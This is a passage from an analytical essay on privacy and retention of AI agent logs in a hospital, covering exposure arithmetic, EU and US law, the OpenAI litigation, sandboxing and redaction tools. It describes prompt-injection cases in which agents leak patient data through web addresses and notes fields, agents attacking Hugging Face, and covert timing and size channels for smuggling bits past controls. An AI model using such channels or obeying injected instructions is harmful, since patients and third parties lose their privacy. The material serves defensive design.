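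A trace contains more than those messages because it also includes the records the agent read. Removing the names may not even work. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a trained model found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. A hospital would need to test any such tool on its own text.

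Even if every name were removed from the log, its wording could still identify people. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (Lison and Anderson, 2025) describes how someone with access to the original documents can search them for a phrase from the de-identified copy. An employee who found "she is working nights" in the log could search the clinic's mailbox for that phrase and find Ruth Hale's email.

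Whether a log is de-identified therefore depends on who reads it. A stranger may find it almost impossible to identify Tom Hale if he has never published anything online, but a neighbour or a colleague with access to the appointment system may do so easily. A supplier that calls its logs de-identified should state which readers it tested and what other information they had. Until it does, the hospital should protect the log in the same way as the records the log came from.

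### A simple measure of exposure

To compare designs, the hospital can estimate how much one breach would expose:

exposure = records per day × days kept × sensitivity weight

When a log contains different kinds of record, the total exposure is the sum of the exposure from each kind. Suppose a clinic runs 200 agent sessions a day and a detector flags 1% of them. The clinic gives a full trace a weight of 20 and a metadata record a weight of 1.

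| Design | Sessions in the log | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces for 30 days | 6,000 | 120,000 |
| Full traces for seven days | 1,400 | 28,000 |
| Metadata for 30 days, with full traces only of flagged sessions | 6,000 | 7,140 |

The last design has by far the lowest exposure, but that ranking depends on the weights. If metadata had a weight of 5, because tool names such as "oncology calendar" can be revealing, the last design would score 30,900, slightly more than the design that keeps every full trace for a week. No study establishes the right weights, so the hospital should try several and check whether the ranking changes.

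The formula also assumes that a thief copies the log once and leaves. An intruder who stays can collect new sessions as they arrive, and would obtain:

sessions stolen = sessions per day × (days kept + days the intruder stays)

For a single theft, cutting the retention period from 30 days to seven reduces the number of stolen sessions by 77%. If the intruder stays for 30 days, the same cut reduces the number from 12,000 to 7,400, or by only 38%. Shorter retention therefore helps most when the hospital also notices intruders quickly.

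Backups and a supplier's copies count towards the days kept, so a log that the hospital deletes after seven days may last for months.

### What the measure leaves out

The formula's first omission is third parties. It counts sessions, but session 8831 includes five people besides the clerk. If that were typical, 6,000 traces would contain 30,000 mentions of people who had not used the agent, although many of the mentions would be of the same few doctors and managers. The hospital could sample the traces and count how many distinct people appear, and how many of them are patients, relatives or staff.

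It also treats ten sessions about one patient as equal to ten sessions about ten patients. The hospital experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that linked sessions are much more revealing. The hospital can measure this directly by using its patient register to count how many patients match the facts in a de-identified trace, first for single sessions and then for all of a patient's sessions together. A design that replaces each name with a stable code would do badly on the second count, because the code links the patient's sessions to each other.

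The formula doesn't account for who reads a trace, which is central to contextual integrity. Counting by volume makes a stranger's theft of 6,000 traces 6,000 times worse than Tom Hale's employer reading only his. But the theft may harm Hale less, because the stranger may never look at his trace, while his employer could learn from it why he has been absent.

Exposure measures the size of a possible leak but does not measure its probability, so a small log on an open server can be more dangerous than a large one that few people can reach.

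### Unmonitored abuse also violates privacy

People who favour detailed logs reply that keeping less detailed ones can also harm privacy. If an intruder uses the agent to steal patient records, a hospital that limited its logs to protect patients' privacy may not notice the theft. Agents can also leak data without an attacker. Mireshghallah describes a test with invented profiles in which leakage rose from 0 to 20% over 50 queries to a model with memory.

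The reply is right that a hospital can't protect privacy simply by logging less. After a theft, a log that shows which records the agent sent out also lets the hospital warn those patients. Without it, the hospital may have to warn everyone or no one.

How much logging this justifies depends on how much data loss the log would prevent and how much it would add. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone copies the clinic's 30-day log of 6,000 full traces, for an expected loss of 120 traces a year. Suppose also that once in ten years someone would use the agent to steal 5,000 patient records, an expected loss of 500 a year. If the full log allowed the hospital to prevent a quarter of that, it would save 125 records a year. Counting a trace and a record as equally sensitive, the log would prevent about as much expected loss as it adds.

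But the hospital could also log less. If an alert based only on the number of records opened prevented a fifth of the loss, it would save 100 records a year. Adding the full traces would save only 25 more, with an expected loss of up to 120. All these figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find for the chance of a breach or the number of thefts that logging content prevents. Still, logging content can only be justified by the abuse that a smaller log would miss, such as a leak through an approved web service.

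The people a log puts at risk may also differ from the people it protects. In the clinic, they are largely the same patients, who might reasonably accept some risk from the log in return for protection against theft. On a public service, an attacker may use an agent against a company with no connection to the service, as happened to Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests. Logging then exposes millions of innocent users to protect outsiders. Serious enough attacks can justify this, but the provider can't justify it as protecting its users' own privacy.

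## What the law requires to be kept and to be deleted

The hospital has to consider the law as well as expected losses when it decides what to log. Some laws require it to record what its agent does, while others require it to collect little data and delete it early. A court can also order it to keep data that it had promised to delete.

### The AI Act's duty to log

If the hospital is in the European Union, the EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit assessment and emergency patient triage. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that only moves appointments probably falls under neither annex, so the Act would not require a log. An agent that also ranked patients by medical urgency might count as a medical device.

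Three articles set out the duties for high-risk systems:

- **Article 12** concerns design. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*: spotting risks and substantial changes to the system, following its performance once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation.
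- **Article 19** requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- **Article 26(6)** gives the deployer, here the hospital, the same six-month minimum for logs under its own control.

The word "lifetime" in Article 12 describes how long the system must be able to log, not how long each entry must be kept. The ten-year period in Article 18, which the software vendor Flux Point Studios also cites, applies to documentation about the system rather than its logs.

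The logging duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

### The GDPR's limits on the log

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to any log that contains personal data, whether or not the agent is high-risk.

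| Duty | Where it stands | What it means for the clinic's log |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Article 5(1)(b) | A manager can't take traces collected to find leaks and use them to rank the clerks by speed |
| Data minimisation | Article 5(1)(c) | The clinic must be able to explain why it needs each field |
| Storage limitation | Article 5(1)(e) | Each kind of record needs a deletion date that follows from its purpose |
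| Security | Articles 5(1)(f) and 32 | Protection must match the risk, which is high for a log full of diagnoses |
| Impact assessment | Article 35 | Before large-scale logging of health data, the hospital must describe it, justify it and assess the risks to the people concerned |

The hospital also needs a legal basis for the log. For a high-risk system, the AI Act's logging duty can provide one, but only for the records it requires. Anything more needs a separate legal basis, and health data must also meet a condition under Article 9 of the GDPR.

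The GDPR gives the hospital reasons to keep records as well as to delete them. After a breach, the hospital normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority and must estimate how many people are affected. A log can help with that estimate. These rules may change, because a separate package on data and cybersecurity is under negotiation. The law firm Freshfields expects agreement in the first half of 2027.

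### Whether the required log needs full content

The two laws are easiest to reconcile if the compulsory log records events but not the text. An entry could show that version 2.3 of the agent opened version 14 of a patient record at 09:14:08 under a clerk's account, and that the system allowed it. The diagnosis would remain only in the patient record.

The wording of Article 12 supports this reading. It requires logs of "events" and contains no general duty to keep prompts or outputs. Its third paragraph lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those systems must log, among other things, the input that produced a match. The legislators evidently could have required other systems to log content too.

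Others read the article more broadly. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each use of the model, partly to identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from confusion over responsibilities or from oversight that nobody exercised.

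That paper asks largely for more kinds of event to be logged. A log can show that Dana Reyes changed the agent's proposed date before she approved it, and still contain nothing about Tom Hale's illness. Without their words, it is harder to establish whether she and the agent misunderstood each other. The appliedAI reading is a stronger challenge, because some faults depend on the exact input. But a provider could keep the inputs of failed sessions, or reproduce the fault with invented patients, without storing every prompt for six months.

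Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs to be kept for at least six months "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law. The GDPR sets no fixed periods, so it's unclear when its storage limitation rule would justify deleting logs sooner. A cautious hospital with a high-risk agent would keep the event log for six months and delete content much earlier.

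Even an event log creates a privacy risk when kept for that long. On the exposure measure used earlier, 200 sessions a day for 183 days score 36,600 as metadata and 732,000 as full traces. The metadata score is higher than the 28,000 for a week of full traces, so the hospital should still leave revealing tool names such as "oncology calendar" out of the long-lived log where it can.

### Who is responsible for which records

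The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The AI Act's roles depend instead on who develops a system and who uses it. If the hospital buys a high-risk agent from a software firm that uses another company's model, the roles would usually be as follows.

| Organisation | AI Act role | GDPR role for the appointment | GDPR role for the logs |
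|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Deployer | Controller | Controller of its monitoring log |
| Software firm | Provider of the agent | Processor | Processor, unless it uses traces for its own ends, such as improving its product |
| Model company | Provider of a general-purpose model | Processor working for the software firm | Processor for logs kept on instruction, probably controller for records it keeps for its own abuse checks |

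The last cell is the most open to dispute. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that decides the purpose of processing counts as its controller, whatever the contract calls it. A company that keeps prompts for 30 days to study attacks on its models appears to be deciding the purpose. If so, it would need its own legal basis for holding Tom Hale's diagnosis, and the hospital would need one for handing it over. The question doesn't arise if a zero-retention contract prevents the company from keeping a copy.

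A hospital that develops its own high-risk agent is both provider and deployer, and so has both sets of logging duties.

### Requests from people who never used the agent

Anyone can ask a controller for the personal data it holds about them, so Joy Okafor can ask about the trace that contains her name. The hospital may struggle to find it, because session 8831 is indexed by the clerk's account and Tom Hale's patient number, while Okafor's name appears only in the text that the calendar returned. To answer her, the hospital would have to search the content of every stored trace. Article 11 exempts a controller from collecting extra data just to identify people, but that is little help to the hospital, which already holds her full name.

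The hospital must then give Okafor the data about herself without revealing the Hales'. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-487/21 that a person has a right to a faithful copy of their data, which doesn't always mean the whole document. The line from the calendar would probably be enough for Okafor. Ruth Hale's request is harder because her email contains her father's treatment dates as well as her own working hours. The hospital would have to consider his interests before sending her a copy, even though she wrote the email.

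Metadata can help answer such requests. In the *Pankki S* case, also from 2023, a bank's customer wanted to know who had looked at his account. The court held that he could learn when and why staff had consulted his data, but normally not their names. A patient could similarly ask when and why the agent had opened his record, and an event log would show this.

A deletion request needs a separate answer for each copy of the data. The hospital may have a legal duty to keep Tom Hale's medical record, but that doesn't justify keeping a second copy in a trace after the investigation it was kept for has ended. A duty under the AI Act to keep records of events would not usually justify keeping Okafor's name, since the name isn't needed to trace what the agent did. If the hospital has passed the trace to a supplier, Article 19 of the GDPR generally obliges it to tell the supplier about the deletion.

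The normal deadline for replying to a request to see personal data is one month. A hospital that deletes traces after seven days must therefore set aside the relevant ones as soon as a request arrives, or it will delete the requested data.

### The order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

On 27 December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The *Times* and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's stored conversations as evidence that the model reproduced their articles. In January 2025 they asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to make OpenAI preserve all of these conversations. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws that give people a right to deletion.

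On 13 May 2025, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider on 15 May, and she refused the next day, according to Law360's *OpenAI*.

The GDPR's right to deletion has an exception for data needed for a legal claim. But it would be hard to show that every deleted chat of every European user is needed for a copyright case, so a court order to keep them all can leave a company with conflicting duties.

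A new order of 9 October 2025 ended the general duty to preserve (Willison, 2025). Logs already saved under the first order remained available in the case, and OpenAI had to keep data from accounts the *Times* had flagged.

OpenAI stated in June 2025 that the order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their prompts or outputs. A court can override a promise to delete, but only for data that exists when the order arrives or that the company stores afterward.

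US courts expect a company to suspend routine deletion of relevant records when it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, even without a court order. A hospital with a short retention period therefore needs a way to preserve particular sessions without stopping deletion for every patient.

### The dispute over 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read the logs. They first proposed a sample of over 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Most people in the sample had simply left their conversations in their accounts.

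OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but the publishers wanted the whole sample. In an order dated 7 November 2025, Wang required OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after removing identifying details, and on 3 December she declined to reconsider.

In its objection of 10 December, OpenAI (2025) made three main arguments:

- The users were not parties to the case and could not object. In 2010 a federal appeals court had overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations, because the judge had not limited it to relevant ones.
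- Removing names and contact details would leave private facts in place, such as medical details, finances and immigration status. The court had protected the *Times*'s own chat logs, which contained similarly sensitive material.
- A less intrusive method existed. OpenAI could search for passages that matched the publishers' articles and use automated classifiers to describe everything else. The publishers' own estimates implied that 0.001 to 0.006% of conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

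Wang had found the whole sample relevant because conversations that reproduced articles related to the publishers' claims, and the others related to OpenAI's defence that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things. According to the National Law Review, she considered three safeguards sufficient for privacy: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the material.

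District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. He said the wiretap case was different because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI.

OpenAI was right that removing names leaves private facts behind, and research on re-identification supports this. But its defence relied on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT, so ordinary conversations became evidence. If OpenAI had supplied only a classifier's summary of those conversations, the publishers could not have checked the labels against the text. Stein's distinction would also be weaker for an agent's traces, because Joy Okafor did not give the agent any information.

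OpenAI first produced the sample on 15 December 2025. The News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers in the case, say OpenAI had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, roughly 1,000 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI on 9 March 2026 to produce another 88 million logs. These logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text.

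On 9 July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. They allege that it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order and therefore had to replace more than a million conversations chosen for the sample. They also allege that it claimed it could not search its logs while holding 78 million conversations it had already stripped of identifying details. None of these accusations is a court finding. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reported the motion and noted that OpenAI did not immediately respond. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* maintains that the company complied with the order to produce the 20 million conversations and calls the demand an invasion of privacy.

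On 2 November 2026, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide the main copyright question without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

In another case, a court went further and made conversations public. After a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, the province of British Columbia and others sued OpenAI, arguing that it should have warned the police when it closed the attacker's account over violent content in 2025. OpenAI had judged that the material did not show an imminent and credible risk. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California refused to keep most of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT under seal. She let OpenAI hide only instructions for making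 weapons and one person's name.

### Reporting and record-keeping duties in the United States

Under section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code, an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The service does not have to search for such material. Since 2024, it has had to preserve the contents of a report for a year, up from 90 days.

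This duty applies even under zero data retention. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company scans images on arrival and keeps any that its classifier flags as possible abuse material for a person to review, including images from zero-retention customers. If a children's clinic sent its agent a photograph of a rash and the classifier wrongly flagged it, the model provider could keep the image.

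US hospitals must also follow the Security Rule under the health privacy law HIPAA. It requires them to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information, but it doesn't list the fields to record or set a retention period for those logs. A separate provision requires hospitals to keep certain compliance documents for six years. Some hospitals apply that period to their logs as a precaution, but the provision doesn't clearly require them to keep raw logs for six years, let alone full traces. A trace that contains diagnoses is itself health information, so the hospital must also record who reads it.

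State laws on frontier AI, the most capable models, apply to the companies that develop the models, not to a hospital that uses one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. If a developer redacts the safety documents it publishes, SB 53 also requires it to keep the full versions for five years. Neither law requires developers to store every user's conversations, but a developer with no usable records could find it hard to work out what happened in time to meet the reporting deadline.

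## Recording less

Few of these laws require complete traces, so the hospital can usually keep a smaller record. It should start by closing routes by which data could leave, because that reduces both the leaks and the need to look for them. Next, it can store less text about the routes that remain. It should remove names from stored text last, because this leaves most of the text in place and mistakes are hard to notice.

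### Closing routes out of the agent

The clinic's agent could send out the address ending in "hale-oncology" because it had a tool that opens any web address, though it needed only bus times. A tool that accepts a stop and a date and builds the address itself gives the agent nowhere to write a patient's name. A list of allowed destinations would also have blocked the outsider's server, but a list alone is weaker protection. EchoLeak, for example, sent its data through a Microsoft service that such a list would normally include.

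Fixed formats restrict what the agent can send to an allowed destination. The taxi company's notes field let the agent write "chemotherapy patient", which a checkbox for wheelchair access would not have allowed. Even a fixed format leaves the agent some freedom, which a designer can measure. If an outsider can tell N versions of a message apart, the agent's choice among them can convey up to log₂ N bits. Identifying one of eight departments takes three bits.

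| Part of the taxi booking | What the agent can choose | Most it can convey | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Any text | No practical limit | Wheelchair box: 1 bit |
| Drop-off point | One of four places | 2 bits | Always the main entrance: 0 bits |
| Pick-up time | Any of 16 suitable minutes | 4 bits | Quarter hours only: at most 1 bit |

The narrower booking can still convey two bits, enough to sort the eight departments into four groups.

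Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose building such limits into a computer's operating system. Before an agent starts, it must submit a manifest listing the documents, tools and web destinations the task needs, and the permitted types and rates of request. The system then builds an environment with only those functions. If the manifest doesn't include web access, the agent has no function for making a web request, even if it follows a prompt injection.

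A gateway outside the agent's environment makes requests on the agent's behalf. It checks each field against a fixed format and pads outgoing data to standard sizes. It also holds the passwords and keys, so the agent never sees them and they should not end up in its trace.

An agent can leak data through a series of individually permitted steps, such as reading a patient record, summarising it and uploading the summary. The design therefore labels data by its source and checks the labels when data leaves. The clinic could require a person's approval before anything from a patient record goes to the taxi company.

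Zhao and colleagues accept that covert channels would remain, and name four.

| Channel left over | Example in the clinic | Limit that would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The gaps between timetable requests | Send requests only at fixed times |
| Size | The length of an otherwise normal message | Send blocks of a fixed size |
| Presence | Whether the agent requests a timetable at all | Cap the number of requests |
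| Content selection | Which drop-off point the agent books | Use templates and short lists of values |

These limits slow the agent down. If the clinic released web requests once a minute, each would wait 30 seconds on average, which is longer than the 21 seconds that all of session 8831 took. Releasing them every five seconds would cut the average wait to 2.5 seconds but give the agent more release times to choose from.

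Nobody has tested these claims. The paper calls AgenticOS a conceptual architecture and reports no working version or measurements. It predicts that the remaining channels would be hard to exploit but gives no figure for how many leaked bits are acceptable. For some secrets one bit is too many, because a single yes or no can reveal whether a patient has cancer. The nearest measured evidence comes from El Yagoubi and colleagues, whose interceptor for messages between agents prevented most internal leaks but reduced the share of tasks completed.

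Narrowing the routes reduces detection only slightly, because a refused request is still a useful signal. The clinic can log the time, the tool and the rule that blocked the request, but it should not copy the refused address into the long-lived log, since the address may contain the secret.

Limits that are too tight soon become obvious, because tasks fail and staff ask for exceptions or turn to unapproved tools. Loose limits produce no such signs, but the clinic can test for them by giving the agent invented patients, having a tester try to extract the patients' departments from it, and counting how many departments the tester gets right.

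### Giving the agent less to read

A trace can't contain data the agent never received. Joy Okafor's name appears in session 8831 only because the calendar tool also returned the appointment next to each free slot. A tool that returned only the free times would keep her name and Dr Amin's sick leave out of the agent's context, the model provider's records and the clinic's log.

An experiment with chatbot prompts suggests that models often need much less personal detail than they get. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) took real prompts that each contained at least three personal details. For each prompt, they searched for the most private version that still produced an acceptable answer, as judged by another model. They could keep a detail, delete it, or replace it with something vaguer, such as "a city in the US".

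When GPT-5 was answering, 85.7% of the private details could be deleted and another 8.6% blurred. With the smallest model tested, only 19.3% could be deleted. A weaker model may therefore need to see more private data to do the same job.

The models that Zhou and colleagues studied were poor at predicting which details they needed, and tended to blur details they could have removed. A designer should therefore remove fields from each tool's results one at a time and check whether the agent still completes its tasks, rather than leave the choice to the agent. The study covered only single prompts, and its method put the deleted details back into the answer afterwards. An agent that needs a real address to book a taxi may need to keep more of them.

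Withholding data from the agent can also remove evidence. If the agent never receives the patient's department, the log can't show whether its choices depended on the department, though they could have done so only if the agent inferred it from something else. Signs that the agent lacks information it needs include wrong bookings and repeated calls to the same tool for the missing information.

### What the default log contains

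For the activity that remains, the clinic can record metadata routinely and add content only when it has a reason. As of April 2026, the OpenTelemetry conventions left content out by default and described two ways to record it. One is to put the text directly in the log, which they describe as suitable for systems still under test, among other cases. The other, which they recommend for live systems with sensitive data, is to store the text elsewhere and log only a reference to it, so that separate access rules can apply.

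The conventions also have separate optional fields for a tool call's arguments and results. The clinic could log what its agent sent to the taxi company without logging the patient record the agent read beforehand, if its software lets it turn each field on or off separately.

Three details could mislead a clinic that relies on the defaults:

- The server address in a record of a model call is that of the AI model's server. The tool-call record has no field for the website a tool contacts, which may appear only in the optional arguments. The clinic needs to record the destination separately to notice an unfamiliar one.
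- A developer can attach a function that uploads messages to other storage. The conventions recommend that it run even when the content switches are off, and even for sessions that the log's sampling leaves out. A log without text therefore doesn't prove that nobody is storing the text.
- Software that already follows an older version should keep doing so by default, so two products that both claim to follow the conventions may record different things.

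The conventions are still under development and, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now have their own repository. The software vendor TrueFoundry reports that recording content remains optional in the current version. The clinic can check its own installation by running a session about an invented patient, then searching for that patient's name everywhere the software stores data.

### Recording a result instead of the text

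Ordinary metadata would miss the note about chemotherapy. A program could inspect the note before the agent sends it and log only its conclusion:

"09:15:40, taxi booking, notes field, 38 characters, health information: yes"

This keeps the evidence that something went wrong without keeping the diagnosis. The labels in AgenticOS could supply a similar entry, such as "contains data from: patient record". But nobody can check the conclusion later. If the program misclassifies "no shared cars" as a medical instruction, the reviewer has no text to correct it against. A better detector installed later can't re-examine earlier sessions either.

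The audit log in AgenticOS uses digests of each input and output. A digest is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text almost certainly changes the code. If the taxi company later produces the note it received, the clinic can compute the note's digest and confirm that its agent sent exactly those words. The clinic can't recover an unknown note from its digest, so the log helps it confirm a suspected leak but not discover one.

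A digest also protects short entries poorly. Anyone who knows that a field contains one of eight departments can compute all eight digests and see which one matches. Including a key in the computation prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

### Keeping the text only after a flag

A detector can also start saving a session's content when it raises a flag, but the most important part may already be over by then. For example, if the detector flags an odd web request, the email with the hidden instructions that led to it arrived several steps earlier and was not saved.

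Sampling rules that act when a record begins are no better. OpenTelemetry lists the operation, provider, model and server address as information such a rule might use for a model call, but none of these indicates whether the session will go wrong.

A short buffer solves this problem. The clinic encrypts each full trace, stores it for a fixed time and then deletes it, unless a flag has moved it to longer storage. If each day's traces have their own encryption key, destroying the key also makes any forgotten backups unreadable. The keys must be kept on a different system from the buffer, because a thief who copies both can read the traces.

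On the exposure measure used earlier, keeping metadata for 30 days and full traces only of flagged sessions scored 7,140. A 24-hour buffer adds the full text of the latest 200 sessions:

198 unflagged sessions × (20 − 1) = 3,762

The new total is 10,902, compared with 28,000 for keeping every trace for a week. A one-hour buffer would hold about 25 sessions during a busy eight-hour day and raise the score only to about 7,600.

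The buffer must keep data for longer than the detector takes to react. One hour is enough for a check that runs during the session. A 24-hour buffer would have preserved nothing from the main attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI copied the agents' message board a week after most of the attack was over. A short buffer also can't help if the clinic notices the odd rhythm only in the ninth session since March, because the earlier sessions will already have been deleted.

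The clinic can count how many flags arrived after the text had been deleted. If this happens often, the buffer is too short or the detector too slow. When the detector doesn't recognise a leak, the text is deleted on schedule, and neither the count nor the log shows that anything happened.

### Keeping a random sample

The clinic can keep the text of a random sample of sessions to find leaks that the detector misses. Random sampling also spreads the intrusion evenly, whereas the detector may repeatedly flag the same pharmacist's sessions.

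A 1% sample of 200 sessions a day gives the clinic about 60 traces a month. The chance that at least one contains a particular leak is

1 − (1 − share of sessions with the leak)⁶⁰

| How common the leak is | Chance of finding it within a month |
|---|---|
| One session in 10 | 99.8% |
| One session in 100 | 45% |
| A single session | 1% |

A sample is good for detecting habits, such as writing diagnoses in a notes field, but will almost always miss a one-off theft. Even if none of the 60 traces contains a leak, the true rate could still be nearly 5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 clean traces.

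Sampling can also hide patterns that span several sessions. If an investigator needs three particular sessions to recognise a pattern, a 1% sample will include all three once in a million cases. The clinic could instead keep every session for 1% of its patients. This would preserve the patterns for those patients, but their logs would be as revealing as under full logging and would need stronger protection.

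### Replacing names with codes

The clinic can replace names with codes in the text that remains from flags, samples or fields it has decided to record. *Proteus* (Goutam, Kippen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for logs on Android phones. The design is based on the observation that investigators often need to know whether two entries concern the same person, but not who that person is.

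Proteus uses two layers. The first is a keyed hash, a calculation that turns a name and a secret key into a code. The same name and key always produce the same code, so investigators can link entries. Without the key, nobody can work back to the name or test a guess. The second layer encrypts the code, so that investigators can make these links only after someone releases the decryption keys:

code = keyed hash(hash key, name)

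stored entry = encryption(key for that day, code)

It works as follows:

1. The phone derives two secrets from a value tied to its hardware and software. One is the hash key, which never leaves the phone. The other is a root key.
2. The root key starts a chain of daily keys. Each day's calculation gives that day's encryption key and the starting point for the next day. Nobody can run it backwards.
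3. When a program writes a log entry, Proteus finds the identifiers in it and replaces each with its keyed hash.
4. It encrypts the hash with the day's key and a fresh random value, so the same hash looks different in every entry.
5. For an investigation, the phone sends the investigator's server the starting point for a chosen date. The server calculates the keys from that date to the present and recovers the hashes.
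6. The phone then changes its root key, so the server can't decrypt later entries.

Suppose the clinic applied this to the entry "09:14:08, opened patient record, Tom Hale", and the agent opened his record again on two later days. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Stage | 3 March | 10 March | 12 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original name | Tom Hale | Tom Hale | Tom Hale |
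| After the keyed hash | 7Q2F | 7Q2F | 7Q2F |
| In the stored log | KD83 | W1ZP | M40T |
| After the clinic releases the keys from 10 March | KD83 | 7Q2F | 7Q2F |

A thief who copies the stored log sees three unrelated codes. The investigator learns that the agent opened the same patient's record on 10 and 12 March, but doesn't learn who the patient is and can't connect those entries to the one from 3 March.

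The clinic can still find a person when it has a good reason. If Joy Okafor asks for her data, it can compute the code for her name and search for that instead of reading every trace. After a theft, it could compute the codes for everyone on its patient register to find out whom to warn. But anyone else who obtained the hash key could do the same, and a computer would take seconds to process a register of 200,000 names.

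Goutam and colleagues ran Proteus on 30.3 million entries from Android logs, and it increased storage by 2.41%. It added a median of 0.2 milliseconds per message on two phones and a tablet. They simulated the hardware that supplies the first secret. They did not test whether investigators could solve actual cases with the codes, although they claim that Proteus preserves the log's full value for investigations.

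Their security argument also has a gap. They claim that an intruder who takes over the phone can't decrypt entries from earlier days, because the phone deletes its old daily keys. But the phone keeps the root key and the chain's start date, and uses them to recalculate old keys when it shares past logs. An intruder who obtained both could do the same, back to when the root key last changed. A clinic that copied the design should store the root key on a separate machine.

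Proteus leaves times, sizes and the rest of each entry readable. Someone who knows when Tom Hale phoned the clinic may be able to pick out his entry, and could then use the code to find his other visits if the keys for those days had been released. Patients in the simulated hospital described earlier were so easy to single out because their visits were linked.

The codes also depend on exact spelling. "Tom Hale", "Thomas Hale" and "Mr Hale" produce three different codes, so the clinic would do better to hash his patient number. When the codes don't match, entries about the same patient look unrelated. The clinic can test for this by entering one invented patient under several spellings and checking whether the codes match.

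### How much redaction tools miss

The software can replace an identifier with a code only if it has found the identifier. Proteus searches for fixed patterns, such as the form of an email address, and its designers recommend that programmers mark sensitive fields themselves. Marking fields works for a patient number in its own field, but not for Ruth Hale's email, where names may appear anywhere.

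Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, compared eight ways of protecting prompts sent to an outside AI model, using 1,300 artificial prompts with 4,014 labelled details. They fully tested four techniques: answering on a local model, redaction, rephrasing, and random word changes. The other four were a trusted execution environment (a hardware-isolated area that the machine's operator can't access), splitting a model between machines, computing on encrypted data, and dividing data among several servers. The researchers only partly implemented or simulated these four, so those results are weak evidence of how the techniques would perform in real systems.

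The table shows the percentage of details that remained in the outgoing prompt, whole or as a fragment of at least four characters. "Indirect descriptions" identify someone without naming them, for example as a finance director whose wife works for a competitor.

| Technique | Personal data | Passwords and keys | Indirect descriptions | Company code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction by fixed patterns | 81.2% | 52.1% | 100% | 90.5% |
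| Redaction with name recognition | 15.3% | 31.8% | 95.0% | 58.5% |
| The same, then rephrasing | 13.9% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 55.8% |
| Redaction with name recognition, then random word changes | 17.6% | 30.3% | 95.0% | 51.7% |
| Local model where possible, otherwise redaction and rephrasing | 0.6% | 6.4% | 43.6% | 31.3% |

The paper's headline result, in the last row, doesn't apply to logs. Most of the improvement comes from prompts that a local model handled, which the researchers counted as leaking nothing because they never left the computer. These were 94% of the prompts with personal data. If the clinic logged those sessions, the log would still contain their text. For a stored trace, the relevant figure is closer to 15%.

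Redaction with name recognition removed every email address and telephone number but missed 12% of people's names and 26% of organisations' names. It missed 80% of employee numbers until the researchers added a rule for the numbers' format, after which it missed none. A clinic should start by adding such a rule for its patient numbers.

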